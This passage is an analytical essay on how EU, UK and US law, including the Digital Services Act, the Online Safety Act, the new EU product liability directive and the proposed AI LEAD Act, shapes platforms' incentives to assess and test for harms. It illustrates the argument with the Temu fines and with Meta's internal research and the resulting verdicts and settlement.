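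Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, not its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). In October the Commission accepted a plan in which Temu promises an analysis specific to its own site and "reliable metrics" for whether its measures work (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*).

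Whether a €200 million fine is enough to deter other companies depends on how often the Commission catches poor assessments. If it catches one in ten, the expected fine for a poor assessment is €20 million. A marketplace could easily lose more than that in sales if a proper assessment led it to remove dangerous products. The Commission could impose a much larger fine, though. Temu's parent, PDD Holdings, had revenue of about $54 billion in 2024, so if the limit applies to the whole group, the maximum fine would be over $3 billion.

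Companies also have a reason to be careful about what they admit, because a candid assessment can become evidence of a failure to act. This is Arlen and Kraakman's liability enhancement effect again. In November the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks, and that it had often failed to follow up the results of spot checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). In Meta's scam case, the Commission likewise argues that Meta should have done more because it had identified the risk. Since the act requires companies to assess risk, they are more likely to be tempted to word an assessment vaguely than to skip it.

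### Which harms a regulator can check

The Commission could prove its case against Temu because anyone can buy a charger and test it. The Commission also had outside evidence in its case against Meta about children under 13, whom Meta's own rules bar from Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) cites evidence from across the EU that roughly 10 to 12 percent of children under 13 use one or both services. It calls Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" and says Meta must change its method.

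Harms that come from a platform's design are harder to check from outside. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it. In July it made preliminary findings about infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Meta's Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). TikTok and Meta hold the records of how people use their apps, so regulators and researchers must ask for them.

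The November case against TikTok concerns "rabbit holes", in which the app shows a user more and more of the same kind of video. According to a Commission press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), if someone keeps watching videos about weight loss, TikTok's system treats this as interest and recommends similar ones. TikTok disputes the findings. An investigator can show the pattern by opening test accounts and watching such videos. To measure how much the pattern damages users' mental health, someone would have to compare similar users who saw different feeds, and TikTok is in the best position to run that experiment. So far the Commission has criticised companies for weak assessments of such harms but hasn't set a standard experiment for them to run.

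The duty to assess a feature before launch has had mixed results. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos. The company had not first submitted a risk assessment, and the Commission opened proceedings within weeks. By August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards scheme from the EU.

Regulators acted on Grok, the chatbot built into X, only after it had caused harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child abuse images, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks. X could have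 tested such requests before launch, although using photographs of children in the test might have created illegal images.

### Do companies grade themselves?

Critics object that companies choose their own measures and pay their own auditors. Sarah K (2026) writes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a piece for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that platforms "cannot mark their own homework". She thinks the Commission has begun to address this by checking companies' methods against independent evidence.

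An audit can confirm that a company followed its own procedure without showing that the procedure would find a harm. If a platform measures bullying by counting user reports, an auditor can check that the count is correct. But Bejar's survey figures showed that users report very few of their bad experiences, so even an accurate count would miss most of the bullying. In the first round, some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was investigating, which were probably the ones readers most wanted to know about.

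The auditors have a reasonable defence. Large accounting firms work under ISAE 3000, an international standard that requires criteria clear enough for different auditors to reach reasonably consistent conclusions. "Effective mitigation" of harm to civic debate does not meet that requirement until someone specifies what to measure. If the regulator doesn't, the auditor has little to work from except the company's own benchmarks. The rules require auditors to carry out their own tests when they have reasonable doubts, but those tests also need a standard for passing.

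The Commission responds that audits are only one check and that it will judge the assessments itself. When it fined Temu, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". The fine supports the Commission's claim, but it came 19 months after the case opened, and the Commission can't buy and test products from every platform each year.

The Commission could instead prescribe more of the measurements. A fixed set would make companies comparable and stop them from choosing whichever figure looked best. But, like the American rules on bicycle brakes, it could miss dangers the regulator had not thought of. It seems sensible to require a few common measures, such as a regular survey of users' harmful experiences, and let companies add tests for risks specific to their products. The act already allows the Commission to recommend such measures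 in guidelines, but the guidelines are not binding.

### The UK Online Safety Act

The UK regulator, Ofcom, gives companies more direction. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services of all sizes, more than 100,000 by Ofcom's estimate. These services had to assess the risk of illegal content by March 2025, and those that children are likely to use had to assess the risks to children by July 2025. Each assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", and the company must keep a written record of it.

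Ofcom publishes profiles of the risks of particular features, such as private messaging, and guidance on what evidence to consider. Its codes of practice list safety measures, and a company that adopts the relevant ones counts as having met its safety duties. This gives a small forum much more certainty than the EU act gives a large platform. But a company can follow the codes without showing that fewer people were harmed, so it has less reason to measure whether the measures work.

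The UK act also requires less disclosure. Only certain large or high-risk services must publish summaries of their assessments, and companies have no general duty to commission a yearly audit. Ofcom can demand the full record from any service the act covers, and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, including one for its risk assessment.

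## Product liability and the duty to test

Regulators in the EU and the UK can check a company's risk assessment before anyone sues. In a product liability case, a court makes a similar check after someone has been hurt. It considers what a competent maker would have found if it had looked.

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect, and each gives manufacturers a reason to look for a different problem. The usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which many state courts follow.

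A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it leaves the factory different from the maker's own design, such as a phone charger with insulation that is too thin. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care, so it has a reason to compare finished units with the specification. Rare faults are expensive to find this way. If one charger in 10,000 is faulty, a firm that inspects 200 at random has about a 2 percent chance of finding one. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to inspect about 30,000.

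A *design defect* affects every unit. Under the Restatement, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that without that design the product was not reasonably safe. The maker therefore has a reason to study how people use and misuse the product, and to compare it with alternative designs. Courts in some states also consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

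A *warning defect* is a missing or inadequate warning about a foreseeable risk. Liability for such defects gives a maker reason to find out what side effects a product has, how common they are and whether users already know about them.

Every copy of an app is normally identical, so manufacturing defects rarely arise in software. Claims over software mostly concern design and warnings, where the claimant usually has to show that the risk was foreseeable. Product liability therefore often works more like negligence than its reputation as strict liability suggests.

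### What a maker has to know

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker who had breathed asbestos dust for over 30 years. The court held the asbestos makers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They had to keep up with the science and test their own products, and greater danger required more research. There was evidence that none of them had ever tested how its product affected insulation workers.

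Under the Restatement, a seller is responsible for knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, even if it ran no tests.

A claimant who alleges a failure to test still has to prove what the test would have shown. In *Valentine v. Baxter* (1999), a case about silicone breast implants, a California appeals court refused to recognise a separate claim for failing to run long-term tests. Causation under such a claim would have depended on the unknown outcome of a test that nobody ran. Courts in many other states also treat a failure to test as part of a design or warning claim, so the claimant must use other evidence to show that the product was dangerous and that testing would have revealed it. This is especially hard in claims about like counts, because the best evidence would come from an experiment only the company can run.

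Many states also require a maker to warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. The Restatement lists four considerations: whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the users, whether a warning would reach them and be useful, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. Makers of most products can wait for complaints or new research, but courts have traditionally expected makers of prescription drugs and medical devices to keep testing and monitoring. App developers have a weaker excuse for failing to monitor or warn than ladder makers do, because they usually know who their users are, can message all of them in a day, and already collect data on how people use the product.

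### The state-of-the-art defence

A maker using the *state-of-the-art defence* argues that nobody could have discovered the risk or built the safer design when it sold the product. Showing that competitors did the same thing is a weaker argument, since a whole industry can be careless.

In 1982, New Jersey's supreme court refused to let asbestos makers defend themselves against failure-to-warn claims by arguing that the danger was unknowable at the time. One of its reasons was that companies would invest more in safety research if they had to pay for hazards they had failed to discover. Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the same court limited that ruling to its circumstances and allowed the defence, but required the maker to prove that the information was not reasonably available or obtainable at the time. Most American courts now accept some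 version of the defence.

The 1982 reasoning fits Shavell's finding that a strictly liable firm gathers the right amount of information. But the 1984 compromise probably keeps much of the incentive to investigate, because a company can far more easily prove that a danger was undiscoverable if it has records of a serious search.

### How a test can help or hurt the company

Favorable test results can greatly help a company in court. Merrell Dow won most of the lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, because repeated studies did not find that it caused birth defects. The company still stopped selling the drug in 1983, partly because of the cost of defending it.

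Bad test results can provide most of the evidence for a claimant's case, as *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) shows. In 1972 the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto ruptured in a rear-end collision, and the fire killed the driver and severely burned a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's own crash tests had shown the tank failing at around 20 miles per hour, while modified prototypes survived at speeds where the standard car did not. The failed tests helped prove that Ford knew about the danger, and the prototype tests helped prove that it could have built a safer car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages because Ford had sold the car anyway. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award.

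Online experiments are even more useful to claimants. If the photo-sharing service shows like counts to half its teenage users and hides them from the rest, the second group is already using the alternative design. A single study could establish the risk, the company's knowledge of it and a feasible fix. The Los Angeles jury in the case against Meta and Google also saw internal company documents.

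Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use an improvement made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective. Courts have mostly declined to extend this rule to the tests and reports that led to the improvement.

### The new EU directive

Courts in continental Europe have rarely ordered much disclosure, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is about to change that. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which left products that went on sale that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

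The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet, and a provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is information or the behaviour of defective software. Open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

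A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The maker cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning may protect the maker less than it would in the United States. The maker also remains responsible for defects that arise later from software or updates within its control. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it is liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

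Apps that were on sale before December 2026 stay under the old rules until an update modifies them substantially. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, an update counts as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. This gives makers a reason to write a broad first assessment, because the more future changes they include, the fewer updates will count as substantial.

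### What happens to a company with no records

Under Article 9, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile or classify its existing data into a new document, but the court cannot use Article 9 to make it run a new study.

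The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 eases this burden through several presumptions that the company can try to rebut. A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.

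A further presumption applies to complex products. If proving a defect or causation would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or causal link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

The table compares four companies facing a plausible claim.

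| What the company did | Effect of Article 9 | Effect of Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and disclosed the results | Claimant gets the results | No automatic presumption, and the results may prove or disprove the defect |
| Tested and withheld the results | Company breaches its duty | Court presumes a defect |
| Never tested | Claimant gets any other relevant data | Court presumes a defect or causation if proof is excessively difficult and she shows it is likely |
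| Left out logging that safety law requires | Claimant gets whatever exists | Court presumes a defect |

A company gains little by hiding a bad test result, because the court will presume the defect that the result would have shown. It can still gain by never running the test, because it then has no result to disclose.

The directive affects a company's incentive to test in two opposing ways. Article 9 makes testing riskier because claimants are more likely to obtain the results. But the presumption for complex products makes claims easier to win against a company that hasn't tested its product, and that company has little evidence to rebut them. In the earlier manufacturer example, a firm tested only if victims had more than a 25 percent chance of winning without its records, or 45 percent if the fix left some harm. The presumptions may raise that chance above the threshold for a faulty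 medical app, where doctors can examine the patient and the app's advice. They are less likely to do so when outsiders have almost no data, because the claimant must still show that her account is likely.

Article 9 of the directive does not require a company to preserve evidence, which weakens the disclosure duty. A company that deleted its test results years before anyone complained could say that they are no longer at its disposal. The directive leaves other penalties for breaching the duty to national law. German courts can hold the deliberate destruction of a document against the party responsible, but a routine policy of deleting files after two years would be harder to challenge.

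The directive's other time limits give companies a reason to keep records. A claim can arise up to ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear, and a company that has discarded good test results cannot use them to defend itself. Companies also cannot always keep bad results secret by sending them to their own lawyers. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states.

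### The development-risk defence

Article 11 contains Europe's version of the state-of-the-art defence, which lawyers call the *development-risk defence*. A company escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it was unaware of the relevant research.

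Courts applying the defence also consider a longer period than before. They look at what was knowable while the product was within the maker's control, which lasts as long as the maker can supply updates. If researchers discover a risk in a five-year-old app that the developer can still update, the developer can no longer call the risk undiscoverable. Developers therefore have a reason to keep following the research after release.

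The law is less clear when a method for finding a defect exists but nobody has applied it. If only the photo service can run the experiment, nobody outside it can show that its like counts harm teenagers. The directive's wording concerns whether knowledge was such that the defect "could be discovered", and randomised experiments are not new. If that wording covers defects that an experiment would have revealed, the defence fails, and the company effectively has a duty to run such experiments. A company would probably reply that accessible knowledge means existing knowledge, and the courts will have to settle the point.

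### Harms outside the directive

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that have no professional use. A parent could bring a claim if a child developed a diagnosed eating disorder, but not if the child only became unhappier. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the directive also ends a €500 deduction for damaged property.

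Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability under the directive. If an AI recruitment tool rejects older applicants, or a chatbot talks someone into a bad investment, the victims must rely on other laws. Product liability gives the developer no reason to measure how often either happens. Nor does it give developers a reason to measure damage to elections or public debate, which has no individual victim with an injury to prove. Only the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess those risks.

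Companies can also escape liability for small effects spread over many people, even when the directive covers the type of injury. Suppose that 10 in every 100 girls who see like counts become depressed, compared with 8 in every 100 who don't (invented figures). Among a million girls who see them, like counts cause 20,000 extra cases of depression. But 100,000 of these girls are depressed, and the chance that like counts were responsible is only about 20 percent for any one of them. Each girl would therefore struggle to show that like counts probably caused her depression. The company might pay nothing for the 20,000 injuries, and its own careful study would be the best evidence against each claim.

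In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of these gaps. It would have applied to claims based on fault, which could include discrimination and other losses that national law recognises. Courts could have ordered developers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose or preserve evidence, even before the victim sued. If a developer refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some cases the court would also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output.

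In February 2025 the European Commission said it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the file, called this a strategic mistake. Critics of the proposal thought it duplicated the Product Liability Directive and the EU's AI Act. The proposal overlapped with them somewhat on physical injuries but very little on discrimination, so developers lost a reason to test for bias and keep the results.

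### National laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the product directive into national law, and many will be late. In a summer survey, Reed Smith found that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. According to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Germany finished in October, when its parliament passed a law that applies from 9 December. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but according to Januschewsky the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

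A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company if her country has not adopted it. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough to create a new right to disclosure. The same untested app may therefore carry more legal risk in Germany than in Spain for a while.

The national laws will also differ in ways that matter for testing. Finland excludes the development-risk defence, so a company there may have to pay even for a danger nobody could have found. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals word the presumption about complex products less strictly, which could make it easier for claimants to use. It is uncertain whether the directive allows this wording.

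### Industry objections

German industry's main complaint is about disclosure. The Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (2026) includes an expert statement to a parliamentary committee from the DIHK, which represents Germany's chambers of commerce. The DIHK argues that companies will have to document development and testing without gaps. A record of a failed or abandoned test could count against a company unless the company also recorded what it changed as a result.

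That describes the incentive fairly, but it also supports the rule, because a company that writes down how it responded to a failed test is more likely to have responded. The idea also has precedent in German law. In 1988 Germany's highest civil court ruled on the case of a small child hurt when a reused lemonade bottle burst. It held that the bottler had to inspect such bottles and preserve the findings, and that a bottler that had not done so would have to prove the bottle was sound when it left the plant. The objection is stronger for small firms, which might save on paperwork by running fewer tests.

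The DIHK also fears that competitors will use weak lawsuits to obtain trade secrets. The BDI, the federation of German industry, raises similar concerns about secrets and abusive claims in its entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register (2026). The directive partly addresses these concerns by requiring a plausible claim and letting courts restrict who sees a document. The DIHK considers this inadequate because the German bill would still let at least one person from each side see the evidence. It wants only the court, or a neutral expert sworn to secrecy, to see it. That would make it hard for a claimant to respond to a test report, since neither she nor her lawyers could read it.

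### The AI LEAD Act

American courts have mostly refused to apply product liability to software, and the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) worries that this will put Europe at a disadvantage. Judges in the US have begun to let some claims over chatbots proceed, and two senators want to settle the question by statute.

Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue their developers. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley said that parents can already sue the manufacturer if a faulty toy hurts their child, and that he saw no reason to treat AI differently. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product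 Liability Standards for AI Systems*, reads the bill as ruling out a defence under Section 230.

Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* largely follows the Restatement on design defects. A claimant would normally have to prove that a feasible alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks. She would not need to if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not expressly define this term. A breach of a relevant safety law would count as a defect, while compliance would be evidence in the developer's favour but would not settle the case.

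The developer would have to warn users about risks it "knew or should have foreseen", but not about obvious ones. According to PolicyRisk, the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18. Congress Docket's summary mentions no separate duty to test, so any such duty would have to come from the words "should have foreseen". A developer that skipped an ordinary safety test would be vulnerable under that standard, but one that skipped an experiment nobody else had thought of probably would not be, and it would have avoided creating evidence of what it knew. The bill's sponsors argue that liability will lead companies to put safety first, but the bill's wording leaves the problem in *Valentine v. Baxter* unsolved.

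The bill gained two more cosponsors in March 2026 but is still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. In February 2026, an Illinois state senator introduced a similar bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

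Members of Congress have also proposed narrower laws. In October 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. That month, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties matter because many of the people an AI system could hurt, such as the victims of a hacking agent, have never used it, so they would not appear in a survey of its users.

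## Internal research at Meta and what the courts did with it

Meta has studied its users in more detail than most companies do, and American courts have now read much of that research. In March 2026 juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found against the company. In August a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay more, and later that month it settled with nearly all the states. Each time, the plaintiffs relied partly on what Meta's staff had written.

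### The survey of bad experiences

Bejar's October 2021 letter drew on an Instagram survey that staff called BEEF, short for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. In mid-2021, they asked more than 200,000 users whether they had had experiences on the app in the previous seven days such as being bullied, receiving an unwanted sexual advance or seeing someone harm themselves. The questions covered private messages as well as the feed.

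The lawsuits later revealed more of the results. About 19 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, and about 8 percent said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. Meta replied that the figures came from users' own accounts and that nobody had reviewed the posts.

The table puts the survey next to the prevalence metrics that Meta published for Instagram at about the same time.

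| Experience | Meta's estimate (share of views) | Survey, ages 13 to 15 (share of users in a week) |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying | 0.05 to 0.06% | Up to 21.8% had been a target |
| Nudity or sexual images | About 0.03% | About 19% had seen unwanted images |
| Suicide and self-harm | At most 0.05% | About 8% had seen it |
| Unwanted sexual advances | None published | 13%, after revision |

The two columns are easy to reconcile for nudity. If 0.03 percent of views show nudity and exposure is random, a teenager who looks at 100 posts a day has about a 19 percent chance of seeing some in a week. But a parent who read that three views in 10,000 broke the rules would be unlikely to guess that one young teenager in five had seen unwanted sexual images that week.

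The gap is harder to close for bullying, because reviewers often can't recognise it without context. Many unwanted advances arrive in private messages, and Meta published no prevalence figure for them, so the survey was close to the only measure the company had.

### Time spent and problematic use

*Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (Lubin, 2026) describes a 2017 email exchange about internal research at Meta. Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, wrote that 1.3 percent of people in the United States spending 30 or more hours a week on the app "sounds like a lot". The researcher replied that it was a judgment call whether the group was big enough to justify a response. Lubin, who testified for New Mexico as an expert, puts the group at about a million people.

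In 2018, Facebook researchers surveyed 20,000 American users about whether Facebook disrupted their sleep, work or relationships and whether they felt in control of their use. Their 2019 paper estimated that 3.1 percent had a problem. Claimants in the federal lawsuits allege that the same survey put another 55 percent in a milder category, which Meta left out. Some of that 55 percent may have had trivial complaints, and a strict threshold is defensible. But without the full distribution, outsiders couldn't tell how much the estimate depended on the threshold.

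Meta continued its research. "Late Night Use", a presentation by its researchers from August 2022, reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 percent used it at hours when it was probably displacing sleep, according to the First Judicial District Court. These figures can't be compared with the 3.1 percent because they cover a different app and a younger group, and are based on behaviour rather than on how people said they felt.

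In March 2024 Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico. If the 18.3 percent rate applied to them, almost 36,000 would have shown signs of problematic use. The top 1 percent of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on it.

Lubin argues that studies of the typical user obscure this group. Suppose 99 teenagers spend an hour a day on an app and one spends 290 minutes. The average is 62 minutes, so a researcher who looked only at the average would hardly notice the hundredth teenager. Similarly, if a feature badly worsens the mood of one user in 100 and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect will be tiny, and a small experiment will probably miss it.

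Long-term harms are easy to miss too. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for the state, said that Meta commonly ran very short experiments. Such an experiment can show within days that notifications bring people back to the app, but it ends too soon to measure how two years of interrupted sleep affect a 14-year-old.

### The study of people who stopped using Facebook

Meta also began research that could have provided more evidence about cause and effect. In a project called Mercury, its researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a *deactivation study*, which compares people who agree to stay off a service with people who keep using it. They planned to have a random sample stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month.

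In a 2020 pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then stopped the project, and its staff wrote that the "existing media narrative" about the company had influenced the results. According to a court filing by school districts and other claimants, unsealed in November 2025, at least one researcher told a senior executive that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee compared staying quiet to tobacco companies knowing that cigarettes were harmful and keeping that to themselves. The claimants also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

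Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman said that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, as other researchers had also found, and that this did not show the effect of using Facebook. The objection has merit, because nobody can give up Facebook without knowing it, so a placebo is impossible. But the planned month-long study would have had the same weakness, and Meta knew that when it designed the project.

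The company did cooperate with a far larger study of the same question. Before the 2020 presidential election, academics working with Meta paid about 35,000 adults to deactivate Facebook or Instagram. Some stayed off for six weeks, and a control group for one. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues published the results on mood in 2025. Six weeks away from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks away from Instagram by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

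This counts against the idea that Meta would never let anyone run such an experiment. It also suggests the full Mercury results might have been fairly mild, and even useful to Meta in court. But the election study covered adults and took more than four years to appear. A comparable experiment on teenagers would have been much more relevant to the lawsuits.

### Los Angeles: $6 million

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a woman aged 20 at the time of the trial, had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. On 25 March 2026 the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta, whose share came to $4.2 million, and the rest to Google. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

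In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so the punitive half of the award depended heavily on what the companies knew. Internal documents are the natural evidence of that knowledge. They were less useful for proving that Instagram had harmed this particular woman, which her lawyers had to show from her own history.

The sum is trivial for Meta, but thousands of similar claims were pending. If 3,000 cases each produced the same award, the total would be $18 billion. Most would probably fail or settle for far less, though a verdict like this one raises the price of settling.

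### New Mexico: $375 million, then $567 million

In New Mexico's case, the jury decided on 24 March that Meta had misled the public, and the $375 million penalty was for that deception. The jury counted 75,000 violations, equal in number to about 38 percent of the state's monthly teenage Instagram users in 2024. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public.

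Internal research is directly relevant to a claim that a company misled the public, because the state has to compare what the company said with what it knew. Some of the most damaging documents concerned adults contacting children. In June 2019 Meta tested what Instagram recommended to people who behaved like groomers, and found that 26 percent of the recommended accounts belonged to teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote in a chat that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. A company can use figures like these to decide which feature to fix, and a court can use them as evidence that the company knew about the problem.

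The judge relied on other internal documents as evidence that Meta knew about compulsive use. Witnesses described a 2018 report in which staff called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like". A May 2020 presentation, "Teen Fundamentals", drew on nearly 80 of Meta's product studies and noted that the part of the brain responsible for judgment was still developing in teenagers. It also included a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and less time spent.

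Most of the evidence on causation came from outside Meta's internal research. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, analysed a 2023 state survey of schoolchildren and adjusted for other influences it recorded. He estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media, and that social media accounted for 26 percent of cases of depressive symptoms. Meta's experts objected that the scientific literature does not establish that social media causes such harm. The judge preferred Ward's account, which he thought fitted the rest of the evidence.

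Ward's estimates seem large compared with those from the deactivation experiments, although the experiments lasted only weeks and involved adults. Ward's estimates also cover all social media, not just Meta's apps, and a survey taken at one point in time can't fully separate children who became depressed after heavy use from those who used their phones more because they were depressed. Meta could have tested the question better than anyone by randomly varying features among its own teenage users and following them for longer than the experiments did, but it had no such study to compare with Ward's figures.

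On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm. Of this, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million is for screening, and $9 million, or 1.6 percent of the total, is for running, improving and evaluating the programme. The state had wanted the plan to last 15 years, but the judge limited it to five and reduced the sum further because other companies shared the blame.

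Meta lost $942 million in New Mexico, and its internal research was at least part of the reason for the penalty included in that total. The other $567 million came from the nuisance ruling, and the judge could still have ordered a company that had never studied its users to pay it. The judge found Meta liable under both the state's nuisance statute, which applies only to someone who acts knowingly, and its older, judge-made nuisance law, which has no such requirement.

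### What the court said about Meta's published figures

Meta published figures on harmful content in its quarterly *Community Standards Enforcement Reports*, but the First Judicial District Court found that these reports did not adequately inform the public about the risks to young users or correct Meta's misleading statements.

Part of the problem was that few users would ever see the reports. Meta's home page had no direct link to them, and app users had to open a menu, choose help and then find the community guidelines. No link appeared when a teenager signed up.

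The judge also cited Lubin's testimony that the reports assess Meta's "own ability to detect problems" rather than how common those problems are. A teenager therefore could not learn from the reports how many users came across suicide, eating disorders or sexual exploitation.

Lubin's description is accurate for removal counts, which rise when detection improves. It is slightly less accurate for prevalence metrics, which can include posts that Meta's automated systems missed. Lubin's conclusion still holds, because none of these figures measures how many teenagers had a bad experience.

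The judge ordered Meta to show teenagers a banner screen at least weekly, with a link to the website that houses the reports containing its figures. He did not hold that the figures were false. The order addresses how hard the reports were to find, but it does not require Meta to change their contents or publish survey results alongside the figures.

### The settlement with the states

The other states' case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in August, with claims from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled less than ten days after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. The two sides filed a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both have agreed to, on 26 August, and the judge signed it the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook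 and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

Reports of the amount vary. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that the main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion, and that a separate deal with Texas for more than $1 billion brings the total to roughly $18 billion. Only about $12 billion of the main agreement is guaranteed, and the other $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. Over ten years, the guaranteed part is about $1.2 billion a year, or around 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

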